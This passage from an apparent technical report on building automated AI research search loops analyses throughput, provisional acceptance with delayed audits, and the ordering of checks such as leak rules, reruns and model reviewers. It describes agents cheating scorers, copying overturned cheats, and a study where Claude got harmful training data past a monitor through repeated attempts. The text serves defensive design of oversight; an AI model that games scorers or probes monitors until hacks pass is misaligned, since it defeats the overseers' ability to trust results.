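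Stopping early can cause a false acceptance only when the decision is to accept the candidate and the test, unlike PACE, doesn't allow for repeated looks at the data.

### Parallel workers

Extra machines raise the number of candidates tested per hour, but they don't reduce the compute each candidate needs or allow a longer chain of improvements in the same time. With 20-minute runs, one machine can finish 72 candidates a day, each building on the last. Eight machines can finish 576, but the longest possible chain is still 72 versions, because a candidate can't start until its parent has a score.

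Novikov and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing per program, but a slow evaluation delays the next generation unless many machines share the work. Splitting one evaluation over ten machines lets the search take more steps in the same time, while giving each machine its own candidate lets the search try more ideas per step.

Evaluations should also run asynchronously, so that no machine has to wait for another. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve does this because its evaluator is often the bottleneck. AIRA2's eight agents also work asynchronously. The drawback is that each new candidate starts without the results of those still running, which matters little with eight machines but more with several hundred.

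### Auditing after acceptance

Some checks are too slow to hold up the search, such as a person reading the code or a second training run. The loop can accept a candidate provisionally, build on it, and discard it with all its descendants if the audit fails. The number of descendants at risk is

candidates per hour × audit delay in hours × share that descend from the audited version

The table applies this to a loop that finishes three candidates an hour.

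| How the loop chooses parents | After a 4-hour audit | After a 24-hour audit |
|---|---|---|
| Always the newest accepted version | 12 | 72 |
| The audited version gets 70% of the draws | At least 8 | At least 50 |
| Evenly from an archive of 50 that keeps everything | 0.24 on average | 1.4 on average |

The expected loss is the loss from a failed audit multiplied by the chance that the audit fails. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* ("An Anthropic study explores how AI can improve safety") puts the share of cheating attempts in Anthropic's alignment experiments at 2.4%. At that rate, the expected loss for a 24-hour audit in the first row would be 1.7 candidates per acceptance. The real figure would probably be higher, since accepted candidates have unusually high scores and cheating raises scores.

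While the audit runs, the loop can build on either the new version or the old incumbent. Work on the incumbent is partly wasted if the new version passes, because it lacks the new gain, and work on the new version is wasted if it fails. If only time is at stake, building on the new version is better when it is more likely than not to pass.

If the audit looks for hacks, provisional acceptance risks more than lost time. Discarding descendants doesn't remove what other agents have already read, and most agents in Vaid's experiments copied a cheat even after an audit had overturned it. Provisional acceptance therefore suits audits that check for lucky results or poor record keeping. The search for hacks should finish before other agents can see the code, and nothing accepted provisionally should leave the loop.

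### How the checks affect one another

Some pairs of checks cover different failures, so dropping either check leaves a gap. Atinafu and Cohen's locks on the scorer and the test data are the clearest example, and code review and run counting are another. A monitor that reads the code can't catch an agent that reruns the same method in search of a lucky score, because there is nothing wrong with the code.

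Other checks miss the same hacks. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of hacks. An independent second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce the share missed to 9%. But if neither reviewer can detect 20% of all hacks, perhaps because both are the same language model, about 21% still get through. The second review takes as long in either case, and its false alarms can still remove good candidates. The ordering rule accounts for this if the builder uses each check's rejection rate among the candidates that reach it. A second reviewer that finds almost nothing new takes a very long time per rejection, so it should run last or be left out.

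A statistical test needs a reliable score, so the scorer has to be isolated before it runs. A leakage test can come later if it is slow. Rerunning a training script on shuffled labels takes a full run, while the significance test takes a fraction of a second and rejects most candidates. The controller can run the significance test first, provided that it treats the result as unproven and sends the proposer nothing until the leakage test has passed.

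A proposer can learn from a check's verdicts how to pass it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that Claude could get harmful training data past a monitor if it had enough practice attempts. Repeated attempts can also succeed without any learning. If a reviewer misses 5% of hacks and the proposer submits 20 different ones, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

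The loop can limit the number of attempts, as *EvoViM* does by allowing one retry per round. It can also return less information to the proposer, which needs the error message from a crash to fix an ordinary bug but doesn't need the reviewer's reasons for calling a program a hack. The results of at least one check should never reach the proposer or influence the choice of parents.

### Candidates per hour and real improvements per hour

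Throughput is easy to measure and easy to optimize by mistake. Suppose a harness loop makes 60 comparisons an hour on 1,000 tasks and keeps every version that scores higher. 2% of its proposals raise true performance by 1.2 points, 49% have no effect and 49% lower it by half a point. Each comparison has fresh random error, and the two versions' results differ on 60 tasks. A second loop uses the same proposer but adds a paired test at the 5% level and other checks, which together cut its speed by a quarter.

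| | Keeps every higher score | Tests each gain |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per hour | 60 | 45 |
| Real improvements accepted per hour | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Harmful changes accepted per hour | 6.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected change in true performance per hour | −1.9 points | +0.4 points |

The faster loop accepts more real improvements than the slower one, but it gets worse overall because it also accepts six harmful changes for each good one. The slower loop improves even though it misses more than half of the real improvements. This result depends on how often the proposer produces harmful edits. If they were rare, the faster loop would do better, much as choosing the best score did no damage in the REUSE experiment on forest data.

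More candidates may not help even if every score is right. In a supplementary run, Ishibashi and colleagues gave OpenEvolve a budget of about $392, matching the cost of the Vesper run. OpenEvolve produced 4,239 circle packings, more than nine times as many as Vesper, but its best score was 2.502, well below Vesper's. OpenEvolve used a different model in that run, which may explain part of the gap.

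A builder can estimate the rate of real improvement by retesting a sample of accepted versions on data that the search never uses, then dividing the total real gain by the hours spent. The retests take time, but a few dozen per run should be enough to show whether the loop is producing real gains.

### A layout for one-minute training runs

Suppose the classifier is small enough to train in one minute. Starting a virtual machine adds 2.4 seconds. The sandbox, the fixed data split and the external scorer are always on, and the other checks run in order of how much time they take per rejection. The rejection rates are assumptions that a builder would replace with measurements.

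| Step | Time | Candidates that reach it | Average time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rules on the code | 3 s | 100% | 3.0 s |
| Training and scoring | 62.4 s | 95% | 59.3 s |
| Three more runs with new random seeds | 187.2 s | 3.8% | 7.1 s |
| Review by a language model | 60 s | 1.9% | 1.1 s |
| Training on shuffled labels | 62.4 s | 1.7% | 1.1 s |
| Total | | | 71.6 s |

With the checks, one graphics processor gets through about 1,207 candidates a day, 13% fewer than the 1,385 it would handle if it only trained and scored them. Reviewing every script before training would cut the daily number to about 715, since the review takes as long as the training.

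The review can come later because a bad script wastes only a minute and can't do much harm in its sandbox. The greater danger is that a script scores well by luck, since the loop produces more than a thousand scores a day from the same search images. The loop therefore sends only the top 4% of scripts to the repeat runs and gives the proposer a yes or a no instead of an accuracy. The builder should put any spare effort into a larger search set and keep a selection set for the finalists.

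About 20 scripts a day pass every check. A cheap model on another machine can audit each one within ten minutes, during which the loop starts about eight new candidates. If a person did the audit the next morning instead, up to 1,207 candidates would be at risk.

### A layout for day-long training runs

When training takes 24 hours, a one-minute review beforehand saves time overall if it rejects more than about 0.07% of scripts, so nearly every check that can run before training should do so.

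| Step | Time | Candidates that reach it | Average time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rules and reviews by two different models | 0.05 h | 100% | 0.05 h |
| Trial run on a little data | 0.5 h | 85% | 0.43 h |
| First part of the full run | 3 h | 68% | 2.04 h |
| Rest of the run, for the better half | 21 h | 34% | 7.14 h |
| Second full run with a new random seed | 24 h | 3.4% | 0.82 h |
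| Total | | | 10.5 h |

Without the checks, every candidate would take 24 hours, so eight machines would process eight a day. The checks raise that to about 18, but they also discard some good scripts. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good scripts and the three-hour cut stops another 20%, 72% of the good ones survive, and the loop finds about 1.7 times as many real improvements per day as it would without checks. Letting one in ten of the stopped runs finish would add an average of 0.7 hours per candidate and show whether the 20% figure is right.

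The second full run is the only slow check left, and the loop can accept a script provisionally until that run finishes. In the day this takes, the other seven machines process about 16 candidates. If three in ten repeat runs fail to confirm the gain, the expected loss is about five candidates even if all 16 build on the new script, compared with all 16 if the machines sit idle.

At this pace, fewer than one script a day reaches the second run, so a person has time to read each one in full before the loop builds on it.
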